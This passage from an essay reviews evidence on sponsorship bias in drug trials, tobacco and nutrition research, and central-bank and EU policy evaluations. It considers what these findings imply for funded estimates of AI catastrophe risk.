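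The same two drugs are tested under both kinds of sponsor, so neither the quality of the drug nor the choice of comparator can explain the difference. Oostrom found that both factors do matter in the wider literature, where companies test more effective drugs and test them against weaker rivals. Simple comparisons by funder mix the effects of these choices with any other effects of funding.

Her most persuasive evidence comes from pairs of drugs that only companies had tested. If the makers of two rival drugs each fund trials comparing them, and each drug does better in its own maker's trials, a real difference in quality cannot explain both results. The sponsorship effect was 0.25 standard deviations, or 83% of the average advantage, in pairs where companies funded every trial. It was 0.16, or 39%, in pairs that included trials without company money. We would expect a larger effect in the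 first group if sponsors cause the difference, because a trial funded by a rival favours the rival's drug, while a government-funded trial should favour neither.

Timing could still explain some of the effect, because sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average than unsponsored trials of the same pair. A drug may have won approval partly because of lucky early results, then performed less well in later trials. Adjusting for the number of years since approval lowered the effect from 0.17 to 0.14, and leaving out trials from before approval lowered it to 0.15, so such luck explains only a small part of it. The estimate also depends on how trials are weighted and which drugs are included. It falls to 0.10 if larger trials get more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

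Some hidden difference between the trials could still matter. Patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored paroxetine trials, at 31% against 23%, so those trials must have differed in something besides the paroxetine. Oostrom compared trials with the same dose and with patients of similar age, sex and initial severity, and the effect did not shrink. But she could not observe other possible differences, such as how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

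### Unpublished trials

Oostrom had expected trial design to explain the gap, according to Drug Discovery News, but her data pointed to publication bias. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug that is exactly as good as its rival, and the drug comes out ahead in five of them by luck. If the company publishes those five and one of the others, readers will see the drug win five trials out of six.

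She had data on 77 unpublished trials, so she could check whether good results made publication more likely. For sponsored arms, a one-standard-deviation increase in efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. For unsponsored arms, the difference was 3 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

It is much harder to say how much of the effect this explains, because most unpublished trials never come to light. Oostrom gives three estimates:

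- Adding each of the 77 unpublished trials to the data once reduces the sponsorship effect by 20%.
- Assuming that each of them stands for four such trials reduces it by about 50%.
- Assuming that companies and other funders ran four trials for every one in the whole sample reduces it by about 90%.

The factor of four comes from a public register of trials. Oostrom's data contained results for only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. The 90% figure also assumes that the missing trials resemble the 77 known ones, each of which is then counted 19 times. That is a strong assumption to base on 77 trials, and Oostrom calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope. Only the 20% figure avoids guessing about trials that nobody has seen. Publication bias clearly explains a large part of the effect, but the claim that it explains most of it depends on an assumption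 about the missing trials.

By comparison, the trial design features she could observe explained about 4% of the effect. The confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal.

If publication bias explains nearly all of the gap, funding distorts the published record more than it distorts any single trial. A doctor who reads one company trial and finds no fault in it may be right about that trial and still overestimate the drug.

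### Pre-registration

If hidden trials are the problem, pre-registration could help by making them harder to hide. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before they enrol any patients, and usually state which outcomes they will measure. A group of leading medical journals announced that it would publish trials starting from July 2005 only if they were registered.

Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. She also found an effect of 0.19 in unregistered trials and almost exactly zero in registered ones, although only 12% of her sample was registered and this difference is statistically weaker.

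Registration may not deserve all the credit, because other things changed in the same years. A 2007 US law required researchers to report the results of many trials, and expectations about openness were rising. Registration also doesn't force anyone to publish, as the 163 registered trials show. It may work mainly by letting outsiders see that a trial took place, which makes a missing result suspicious. It came too late for many drugs in use now, whose makers won approval with trials from before 2005.

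The newest guidance goes beyond registration. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a trial's protocol, the plan written before the trial starts, should contain. Researchers should explain why they chose the comparator, say where others can read the statistical analysis plan, and describe any authority the sponsor has over the design, analysis and reporting. These items concern disclosure, so a company can still use a weak comparator if it explains the choice.

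### Evidence of little or no effect

The best-known negative result concerns statins, which lower cholesterol. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* had suggested that financial conflicts of interest might influence the evidence from trials comparing statins with each other. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, reanalysed the evidence from 183 randomised trials, 146 of them company-sponsored.

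They used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. If some trials compare statin A with a placebo and others compare statin B with a placebo, the two sets together allow an indirect comparison of A and B. This let them account for the actual strength of each statin at each dose. In every company-sponsored trial, they marked the arm that the sponsor would want to win and checked whether those arms did better than the rest of the network implied.

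There was no clear sign that company funding affected the results. The average difference between company and independent trials was 1.77 mg/dL of LDL cholesterol, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −11.12 to 7.66. Company trials did not rely more on easy comparators, since 44% of them used a placebo control, compared with 43% of the others. Of the 35 distinct comparisons in the independent trials, 31 also appeared in company trials.

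The earlier impression of bias may have come from which companies funded which comparisons. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, funded every direct trial of it against Pfizer's atorvastatin. If rosuvastatin lowers cholesterol more at the doses tested, nearly all of those trials could favour it without being biased, and a simple count of results would still show a strong funding effect.

Naci and colleagues admit that their test had low power, and the wide interval leaves room for a modest bias. They rely more on the side-by-side estimates for each statin and dose, which overlap heavily. They also give reasons why statins may be unusual. Laboratories measure cholesterol, which leaves less room for judgment than a psychiatrist's rating does. Doctors know that higher doses lower cholesterol further, so a company would struggle to disguise an unfair dose. Withholding results also does not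 seem to have been common in this field. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* even found the opposite difference in animal experiments.

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison beyond statins and antidepressants to medicine as a whole, using 264 meta-analyses that contained 2,725 trials. Trials in the same meta-analysis address roughly the same question, so comparing them by funder is much fairer than comparing trials of unrelated treatments. The study used a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials reported larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is no clear effect.

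The average combined two kinds of study that the researchers had planned in advance to compare. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that measured only whether a company had paid, and 0.88 (interval 0.79 to 0.97) in studies that measured whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial. If this difference holds up, a sponsor's control matters more than its payment, which is consistent with a causal effect. The difference comes from comparing subgroups of only eight studies, and the researchers say it needs confirmation.

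A larger project should provide that. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe COMFIT, a database of 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. At that ratio, if independent trials gave a treatment an odds ratio of 0.80 for some bad outcome, commercially funded ones would give it about 0.72. The difference is real but much smaller than Oostrom's. Funding was unknown for 35% of the trials. The centre that leads the project expected its main publication in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*.

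Some critics would drop the idea of a funding bias altogether. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that no clear mechanism has emerged and that evidence of a systematic error in the sponsor's favour is lacking. He uses Cochrane's definition of bias, a systematic departure from the truth in a study's results or inferences, and by that definition he has a point about many individual trials. His objection is weaker for the published record as a whole, because Oostrom's evidence on unpublished trials provides a mechanism and an estimate of its size. If only six of a drug's ten trials are published, the published results can mislead patients even if each of the six trials was sound.

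If money distorts results, more money or closer ties should distort them more, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias*, a post on Hilda Bastian's blog Absolutely Maybe, reports that a 2022 review found no adequate studies of the amount of sponsorship and very few of its type. Oostrom found larger sponsorship effects for drugs with larger markets, but notes that this could also be because flattering trials had helped to create those markets.

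### From a trial to a single probability

A trial's sponsor can intervene at several points between the idea and the published paper. Only some of those points exist when the output is a single estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

Of the ways a funder can influence a drug trial, the choice of question applies most directly to risk estimates. In 2001 a trial backed by Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, found that the herbal remedy St John's wort did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's keenest supporters didn't claim it worked for such patients. The finding could be correct and still answer the question that suited Pfizer. Whoever commissions a risk estimate can likewise choose the definition of catastrophe, the deadline and the regulation that experts should assume. Readers can allow for these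 choices if they see the exact wording of the question, but they often don't see it when a p(doom) is quoted as a bare percentage.

A single estimate of the probability of catastrophe has no counterpart to a weak comparator or a convenient dose, because it doesn't compare one thing with another. But a sponsor can introduce a weak comparator by asking for two estimates, such as the risk with and without the policy it favours, and choosing an implausibly reckless alternative to that policy.

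A company can have a great deal of control over the analysis of a trial it funds. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reproduces, as an example of good disclosure, a statement that Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing of a trial it funded. A single expert's risk estimate leaves nothing to reanalyse, but a group's estimates can be combined in different ways. If five experts put a risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 12%, and the organiser can accurately report either one. Fixing the rule for combining estimates in advance removes that freedom, as a published analysis plan does for a trial.

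Non-publication may well be the strongest route from funding to favourable results in drug trials, but it works differently for probability estimates. A sponsor could commission three expert panels and release only the estimate it liked, or invite some individuals to speak and ignore the rest. Either would cost less than withholding a $35 million trial and would be harder to discover, because regulators and registers hold records of trials, whereas an opinion nobody asked for leaves no record. This selection would affect which estimates people hear without changing any individual's own probability.

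Readers of a drug trial can compare its conclusion with its data, which is how the Cochrane review could measure agreement between the two. A risk estimate of 10% stays the same however a press release describes it, but the number is itself the conclusion, so readers have no separate result to check it against.

The most direct way for money to influence an estimate of catastrophe would be to change the expert's judgment, and the best drug trials are designed to prevent that. In a double-blind trial, the psychiatrist who scores a patient's depression doesn't know whether the patient took the sponsor's drug. An expert on AI risk can't be blinded to whether their own estimate is high or low, and usually knows who is paying. Oostrom's effect of 0.17 standard deviations therefore comes from a setting where the sponsor had little opportunity to influence the judgment being measured. It doesn't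 show how large the effect would be, or whether there would be one, where the sponsor could influence that judgment freely.

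## Tobacco and nutrition: studies of harm

Tobacco and food companies usually want a risk to look small, whereas drug companies want a benefit to look large. Research on smoking and diet is therefore closer than drug research to the argument about AI and pandemics, which is also about the size of a risk. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) treats tobacco and soft drinks as precedents for research paid for by technology companies. In most of the comparisons below, papers with industry ties reached favourable conclusions at least three times as often as other papers, a much wider gap than in drug trials. But a gap doesn't show which side is wrong, and some researchers argue that people who dislike a harmful product distort the evidence too.

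### Passive smoking

By 1990 the remaining scientific dispute about cigarettes was over passive smoking. The risk to any one person is small. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, estimated that the lung cancer risk was equivalent to that of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. A risk that small is easy to dispute, because modest errors in recording who lived with a smoker could create or hide it. It still mattered a great deal to tobacco companies because it was a reason to ban smoking in offices and restaurants.

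Law reviewed a book by P. N. Lee, who had argued for many years that passive smoking was harmless. Expert committees in several countries had concluded otherwise. Law complained that the book did not disclose Lee's work as a consultant to the tobacco industry.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California examined how closely authors' ties to the tobacco industry were associated with their conclusions. They collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 and recorded whether each one concluded that passive smoking was harmful. Assessors who did not know the authors' names scored the quality of the articles. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the industry if the author was known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored. They could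 not have relied on the articles to identify these ties, because three quarters did not disclose their funding sources.

Of the 31 reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio for this conclusion associated with industry affiliation was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5), and no other factor made a clear difference.

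The British Medical Journal news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this as "88 times more likely". But the shares finding no harm were 94% for affiliated authors and 13% for the others, so affiliated authors were about 7 times as likely to reach that conclusion. This is the figure to compare with the Cochrane review's risk ratio of 1.34 for conclusions in drug and device studies, though even that comparison needs care.

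One problem with comparing risk ratios is that the maximum possible ratio depends on the comparison group. If half of independent papers are favourable, the ratio can't exceed 2, however biased the sponsored papers are. For passive smoking, where 13% were favourable, it could have reached 7.5. Percentage points give a fairer comparison. The gap was 80 points for passive smoking. For drug studies, a ratio of 1.34 would mean a gap of 17 points if half of the independent studies were favourable.

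A drug trial produces new data under a protocol, whereas a reviewer decides which existing studies to believe, and very few of these 106 reviews were systematic. A reviewer could also count as tied to the tobacco industry just for taking part in a sponsored symposium. A company would naturally invite speakers who already doubted the danger, so the ratio of 7 reflects that selection as well as any effect of money on reviewers' conclusions.

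Passive smoking is now known to be harmful, so the reviews of it, unlike most of the research compared here, can be checked against the answer. The affiliated reviewers were wrong in the direction that suited the industry. This comes close to sponsorship bias in Reutlinger's strict sense, at least for the reviews as a group.

### E-cigarettes and heated tobacco

Tobacco companies now also sell e-cigarettes, which vaporise a liquid containing nicotine, and heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it. They market both as less harmful than cigarettes. Nobody yet knows whether heated tobacco is less harmful, or by how much.

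*The evidence that tobacco industry-affiliated studies are more likely to support industry* (Glantz, 2023) summarises a Japanese review of 134 papers that compared heated tobacco with cigarettes. Of the 87 papers with industry ties, 49 concluded that heated tobacco was the more desirable product, compared with 9 of the 47 independent papers, a risk ratio of 2.9. All 134 papers measured substances in the body and other indirect signs rather than disease, so nobody can check either group's conclusions against who later fell ill.

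A larger comparison, *Conflict of interest in research on novel tobacco and nicotine products* (2026), covers 867 articles from the second half of 2024 on e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. Blinded reviewers classified the abstracts as for the products, against them or neutral. Of the 57 articles with industry ties, 37 were in favour and 7 against. Of the other 810, 70 were in favour and 569 against. Articles with ties were thus 7.5 times as likely to be in favour, and the adjusted odds ratio was 19.6. More than half of the articles with ties did not mention them in the conflict-of-interest statement.

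Braznell, Dance and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of heated tobacco products on biomarkers of potential harm and adverse*, found 40 trials of heated tobacco, 29 of them affiliated with the industry. Only nine lasted longer than five days, and in 19 the participants used the product just once or for a few minutes. Such trials cannot detect a lung disease that takes decades to develop. The ten independent trials were also short, with none exposing people for much more than 90 minutes. The longest trials, at 12 months, were affiliated with the industry.

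The independent trials did not contradict the industry's findings on short-term effects. In eleven trials that kept people in a clinic and compared heated tobacco with cigarettes, eight of them independent, most biological markers favoured heated tobacco. Longer trials in daily life, nearly all run by companies, gave more mixed results. People assigned heated tobacco reported unwanted medical events about as often as people assigned cigarettes (risk ratio 1.01, interval 0.87 to 1.16), and nearly all of that evidence also came from the industry. So a company's own data can fail to support the claim that its product is safer.

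Braznell and colleagues were more worried about missing data. They judged 13 trials to be at high risk of bias from selective reporting, a problem they saw particularly in industry trials. When Philip Morris International first applied to market its heated tobacco device IQOS in the United States as a lower-risk product, its study reports became public, but the reports published for the renewal had passages blacked out.

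Funding seems to matter less on the narrower question of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. Cochrane's review, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, reaches the same conclusions with and without the industry-funded studies. Whether somebody has stopped smoking is also much less open to interpretation than whether a product is "more desirable". The review also shows that studies can be hard to sort by funder. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse paid for one of the trials, but the trial's lead author had declared support from Philip Morris International, the e-cigarette maker Juul and several drug companies.

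Two studies found that papers with drug-company ties were more likely than others to favour e-cigarettes, even though drug companies sell competing products, nicotine gum and patches. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* found that these papers were 1.59 times as likely to do so, and found no such association for other companies. *The fallacy of science is science* reported an odds ratio of 2.87 for drug-company ties and 29.95 for tobacco ties.

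A plausible explanation is that doctors who specialise in helping smokers quit attract drug-company grants and also welcome anything else that might work. If so, the grants went to researchers who were already open to vaping and did not influence their conclusions about it. Papers from England had 2.4 times the odds of a favourable result, about as large an association as for drug-company ties. English health officials have been unusually supportive of vaping, and researchers can adopt that view without receiving a grant.

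### Sugary drinks and meat

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, compared 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks make people gain weight. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, so they counted 18 conclusions. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the reviews. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with food-industry ties found insufficient evidence of a link between sugary drinks and weight gain, compared with two of the other twelve. Conclusions from reviews with industry ties were thus five times as likely to find the evidence insufficient (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34).

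The reviews' estimates differed much less than their conclusions. In a 2008 review with ties to the American Beverage Association, each extra serving was associated with an increase of 0.03 in children's body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height), with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07. The review called the association "near zero". An independent 2013 review found an increase of 0.06 for each extra daily serving, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.10, and concluded that sugary drinks promote weight gain. The two intervals mostly overlap, and the whole difference could be due to the second review including more studies. Yet a count of conclusions would put the two reviews on opposite sides.

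Only six conclusions came from reviews counted as having industry ties, so one doubtful classification matters. The one such review that did link sugary drinks to weight declared a connection with the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which has no obvious reason to defend soft drinks. If that review is counted as independent, the share of conclusions that did not find a link becomes five out of five for reviews with ties and two out of thirteen for those without, and the ratio rises to 6.5. Two of the five reviews that suited the drinks industry have the same lead author, so those five are not fully independent of one another either.

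Reviews of diet drinks show a similar pattern. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship, and Author* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Of the 22 reviews by authors with a financial conflict of interest, 18 reached favourable conclusions. Only 1 of the 9 reviews by authors without a conflict did so, a figure that Mandrioli and colleagues corrected in 2020 from the 4 of 9 first published.

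| Papers compared | Industry ties, favourable | Others, favourable | Risk ratio | Odds ratio, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking, reviews (Barnes and Bero) | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 7.0 | 94 |
| Heated tobacco (summarised by Glantz) | 49 of 87 | 9 of 47 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| New nicotine products (*Conflict of interest in research on novel tobacco and nicotine products*) | 37 of 57 | 70 of 810 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
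| Sugary drinks, reviews (Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Diet drinks, reviews (Mandrioli and colleagues) | 18 of 22 | 1 of 9 | 7.4 | 36 |

Each row concerns a single controversy that somebody thought worth investigating. A broader review of nutrition research gives a much smaller estimate. Nicholas Chartres, Alice Fabbri and Lisa Bero searched for every report that had compared industry-sponsored nutrition studies with others. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016) covers the 12 reports they found and pools the eight that could be combined. Sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to have favourable conclusions, but the interval ran from 0.99 to 1.72, so there may be no effect. The estimate is almost the same as Cochrane's for drugs and devices, which rests on many more papers. Nutrition may well have a funding effect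 of the same size, but the evidence in 2016 was too limited to establish it.

In a 2026 review by Teimouri and colleagues of 500 papers on meat, papers with industry ties were about 8 times as likely as those without to reach favourable conclusions about eating meat. Overall, 262 papers (52%) were unfavourable, 133 (27%) were neutral or mixed, and 105 (21%) were favourable. Of the 78 papers (15.6%) with declared ties, three were unfavourable, compared with 207 of the 323 without. All 16 papers with an author from the meat industry or an organisation friendly to it were favourable, as were 47 of the 63 that the industry helped fund.

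Teimouri and colleagues conclude that industry ties "remain the primary driver" of the difference, which is more than their data can show. The papers with ties included many more experiments. An experiment that feeds people beef for a few weeks can measure their cholesterol, but the evidence on cancer comes from following people for years. The two groups of papers may therefore cover different illnesses, and the adjusted odds ratio does not account for this. The groups also differed by country, with American lead authors on 62% of the papers with ties and 14% of the rest.

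This makes nutrition weaker evidence than tobacco, despite the similar ratios. Outside the meat review, the numbers are small. The sponsors' interests also vary. A soft-drink company may sell sugary drinks, diet drinks and bottled water, and would like a different answer about each. The money in the meat review came from trade bodies such as the Beef Checkoff, an American programme that farmers pay into, and not from individual meat companies. These bodies also fund research on subjects where the industry has little to hide.

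Disclosure is the third difficulty. Teimouri and colleagues, like Bes-Rastrollo's team, relied on what authors declared, while Barnes and Bero used information from other sources. Of the 63 papers with meat-industry funding, 30 declared no conflict of interest. Papers with unclear ties were favourable more often than those without ties and less often than those with them, so some of them probably had ties. Hidden ties among the supposedly independent papers would make the measured gap too small, so missing disclosures make the exact ratio less trustworthy but don't suggest that there is no effect.

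The evidence of intent is also better for tobacco than for meat. Court cases forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents, which show executives planning to use research to create doubt. No evidence on that scale exists for the meat industry.

### White hat bias

All these comparisons use papers without industry ties as the baseline. In 2010 two obesity researchers, Mark Cope and David Allison, argued that such papers can be biased too. They used the term "white hat bias" for distorting information to serve ends that people see as righteous, such as protecting children from soft drinks.

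Cope and Allison's best evidence concerns two trials that tried to get young people to consume fewer sugary drinks. In the first, a school programme in England, the share of overweight children rose in the control group and stayed about level in the programme group, but average BMI did not differ clearly between them. The second, an American trial with teenagers, found no clear effect on BMI overall, only among the heaviest participants. Cope and Allison read the papers that cited these trials. By their count, 84% of the papers citing the first and 67% of those citing the second made the results sound better than they were, while hardly any made them sound worse.

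Random carelessness would not produce such a lopsided pattern. The count depends, however, on what Cope and Allison regarded as misleading. A paper that mentioned only the change in the share of overweight children was quoting a real result, though selectively. Cope and Allison also reported signs that independent studies of sugary drinks were more likely to be published if they found harm, and described similar problems in research on whether breastfeeding prevents obesity.

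Cope and Allison had declared income from food, drink and drug companies, among many other sources. Allison later co-wrote one of the five reviews that found the case against sugary drinks unproven, and that review had ties to Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. Readers may reasonably suspect a motive, but anyone can easily check Cope and Allison's charge by comparing a citing paper with the trial it cites.

Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the independent reviewers were the biased ones. They argued that a food company wants to sell food, while a researcher wants to find the truth or, at worst, advance a career. This argument is weak, because an alarming finding can advance a career. Their better argument is that the largest and best trials in children, which appeared later, supported a harmful effect of sugary drinks. If so, the independent reviewers were right, even though some of their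 colleagues exaggerated the early evidence.

A newer version of the charge concerns vaping. *Reverse spin bias* (2026), by Renée O'Leary, Giusy Rita Maria La Rosa and Riccardo Polosa, examines 16 systematic reviews of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting smoking. According to Asian Trader's *Researchers say vaping benefits are being ‘spun away’*, 13 of the reviews found e-cigarettes significantly more effective than the alternatives. Of those 13, only three recommended e-cigarettes, five advised against them and five made no recommendation. O'Leary and her co-authors attribute this mismatch partly to reviewers' existing opinions and partly to journals' wariness of favourable findings about nicotine.

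A reviewer can believe that e-cigarettes help people quit and still decline to recommend them, because a recommendation also depends on long-term safety and trial quality. So the ten reviews are not ten cases of bias. A stricter standard for e-cigarettes than for nicotine patches with similar evidence would be a stronger sign of bias. In a 2023 correction to an earlier paper on biased reporting, O'Leary, one of the critics, declared past support from a company that had received money from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International set up and financed.

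If white hat bias is real, part of the gap between sponsored and independent papers comes from bias in the independent ones. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence would make 30% of papers favourable to a product. If 60% of industry papers and 20% of independent papers are favourable, the risk ratio is 3, but industry papers are favourable only twice as often as they should be. The rest of the ratio comes from independent papers that were too harsh. Researchers can separate the two biases only if they know what a fair reading would conclude, as they do for passive smoking but not for heated tobacco.

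Critics of AI philanthropy could use Cope and Allison's result to argue that a foundation's interest in a good cause can also bias research. The result supports part of that argument, because people with nothing to sell overstated evidence in the direction of more harm, which is the direction in which Weiss-Blatt thinks AI-risk donors push. An estimate is therefore not necessarily neutral just because no company paid for it.

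But Cope and Allison did not sort the citing papers by who had funded them. Their result shows that conviction can distort how researchers describe evidence. An AI researcher who sincerely fears extinction might exaggerate just as much on a university salary as on a foundation grant. In that case, foundation money would matter mainly through which researchers it supports. To blame the grants themselves, a critic would have to show that grantees exaggerate more than equally worried researchers without grants.

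Vaping research could provide a test of this kind because a rich philanthropic funder supports the side that stresses harm. In 2019 Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $160 million to a campaign against youth vaping and flavoured e-cigarettes. Researchers could compare papers by people funded by Bloomberg, by industry and by neither. The comparison of 867 articles covered only ties to the tobacco and nicotine industry, so any articles by Bloomberg grantees are among the 810 counted as having no conflict.

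## Policy research: sponsors with no product to sell

Central banks, ministries and regional governments pay for a lot of research on their own policies, though they have no product to sell. In central banking, the best-documented case, the banks' own researchers report more flattering results than outside researchers do. The evidence is much thinner than for drugs or tobacco, and none of the comparisons below covers charitable foundations, the kind of sponsor in Weiss-Blatt's argument about AI donors.

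Profit is only one of the interests that could bias a result in a sponsor's favour. Researchers also have a career interest if a welcome finding makes promotion, a new contract or the next grant more likely. People who believe in a cause or a programme want it to succeed whether or not they gain from it. A drug company's scientist may have all three interests at once, so their effects can't be separated in drug trials. Research for a sponsor with nothing to sell largely removes the profit motive and leaves the other two.

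### Central banks on their own bond buying

After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks created money and bought bonds with it to revive their economies, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Its effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same economy without it. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) reviews 54 papers that estimated the effect on output or prices in the United States, Britain or the euro area. It converts the estimates to a common scale, the effect of buying bonds worth 1% of GDP, and compares papers by central-bank staff with those by academics.

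| Estimate | Papers with a central-bank author | Papers without |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rise in output, mean | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Peak rise in output, median | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Peak rise in prices, mean | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Peak rise in prices, median | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

At these averages, a programme worth 10% of GDP would raise output by 2.8% according to the central-bank papers and by 1.1% according to the others. The gap remained when Fabo's team looked only at published papers and when they controlled for the type of economic model. The abstracts of central-bank papers also contained more positive adjectives.

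The size of the gap depends heavily on a few papers with very large estimates. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reanalysed the data with methods that give these outliers less weight. In the simplest comparison, the extra peak effect on output reported in papers written entirely by central bankers fell from 0.16 percentage points to 0.06 with one method and 0.02 with another. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for prices were similar, but the differences in tone remained.

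Weale and Wieladek wrote some of the papers in the sample, including one while both worked at the Bank of England, so they have a stake in the answer too. Their statistical point is sound, but the large outliers all came from papers with a high share of central-bank authors. If working for a central bank occasionally produces a very high estimate, a method that gives outliers less weight will also understate the employer's effect. The medians in the table differ as well. The fairest reading is that central-bank papers are more optimistic on average, but the typical one may be only slightly so.

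Fabo's team also looked for a career motive. They found 33 cases in which an author stayed in central banking and had a job update recorded within five years of the paper. Nineteen were promotions, four were demotions and ten left the author's rank unchanged. Estimating a peak effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with a rise of about 0.6 ranks on a six-point scale, a little more than half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. But they found no such link for estimates of the effect on inflation, and the link with output was no longer statistically significant when they included authors without a job update. Fabo's team blame out-of-date online CVs for that, which is plausible but hard to check.

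The German Bundesbank's leaders publicly opposed the European Central Bank's bond buying, so if researchers lean towards their employer's view, Bundesbank papers should find smaller effects from QE than academic papers do. They did for output, where their average peak effect was 0.88 percentage points below the academic average, while the average for other euro-area central banks was 0.44 points above it. However, only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output.

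Managers have the opportunity to influence results. Fabo's team surveyed heads of research at 24 central banks, and nine said that management reviews every paper before its release. At eight banks, the board at least sometimes approves papers. A review can improve a paper without biasing it, so the survey can't show whether managers use reviews to get the results they want. Fabo's team also recount a case from the World Bank, where a study found that aid payments were followed by jumps in the recipient countries' deposits in financial havens. According to The Economist, the study passed internal peer review, but "higher officials" then blocked it. It came out in 2020 after a long delay.

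The most obvious innocent explanation for the gap is that central bankers may understand bond buying better than academics do, in which case their higher estimates could be right. Fabo's team reply that the two groups publish in journals of similar standing, but a journal's standing is weak evidence of how well an author knows the bond market. Staff should know most about their own bank's programme and be keenest to defend it, yet the team found that they were no more optimistic about it than about other banks' programmes. This counts somewhat against both explanations, although few papers covered more than one programme, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

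Selection could also explain the gap. Economists who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks, while sceptics stay in universities. Fabo's team have no evidence for or against this. Their comparison shows that a gap can arise without a commercial product, but it can't separate the effect of ambition from that of prior belief. Following economists who move between universities and central banks would help, because beliefs they already held should persist after the move.

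### Governments that commission their own evaluations

The European Union spends about a third of its budget on Cohesion Policy, which pays for investment and training, especially in poorer regions. The regional authority or ministry that manages a programme also commissions its evaluation, often from a consultancy or research institute. EU rules require evaluators to be functionally independent of the authority, but they still depend on it for the contract.

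Asatryan, Birkholz and Heinemann (2024), in *Evidence-Based Policy or Beauty Contest?*, analysed the abstracts of 2,259 of these evaluations. They had GPT-3.5 score each abstract 50 times, from −1 (very negative finding) to 1 (very positive), and averaged the scores. They also scored two samples of 132 abstracts by hand. The correlation with the model's scores was 0.998 in one sample and 0.723 in the other. The lower figure is more believable, because hand scores on a five-step scale could hardly match a continuous score almost perfectly.

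About twice as many evaluations scored above zero as scored zero or below, and almost none were very negative. That alone doesn't show bias, because most of the programmes may have worked. Asatryan's team therefore compared each country's average score with four sets of estimates of how much the funds had raised growth or employment there. The scores were uncorrelated with the three sets based on past data and negatively correlated with the fourth, which came from the European Commission's own economic model. The four sets agreed with one another to some extent.

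This is good evidence that the evaluations are a poor guide to where the money raised growth, but weaker evidence that they are too favourable. Two rankings of countries can disagree without either being too generous overall, and an abstract may be favourable because a training course reached its target number of students, which has little to do with national growth. The study also has no comparison group of evaluations that somebody else commissioned, so it doesn't measure a funding effect the way the drug studies do.

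Asatryan's team compared evaluations from places where the authorities had more or less control. They report that findings were more optimistic where authorities were more involved in the work and where a few groups of evaluators dominated the market. *How to Make Evaluations of EU Cohesion Policy More Credible* (Asatryan, Birkholz and Heinemann, 2024) reports that 71% of the evaluators who answered its survey described the authorities' involvement as at least somewhat intense. The market is also very local, and only 82 of 2,517 authors had worked on programmes in more than one country. A consultancy that annoys the local authority may therefore have few other customers, which gives it a financial motive to please the authority, even though the authority itself has nothing to sell.

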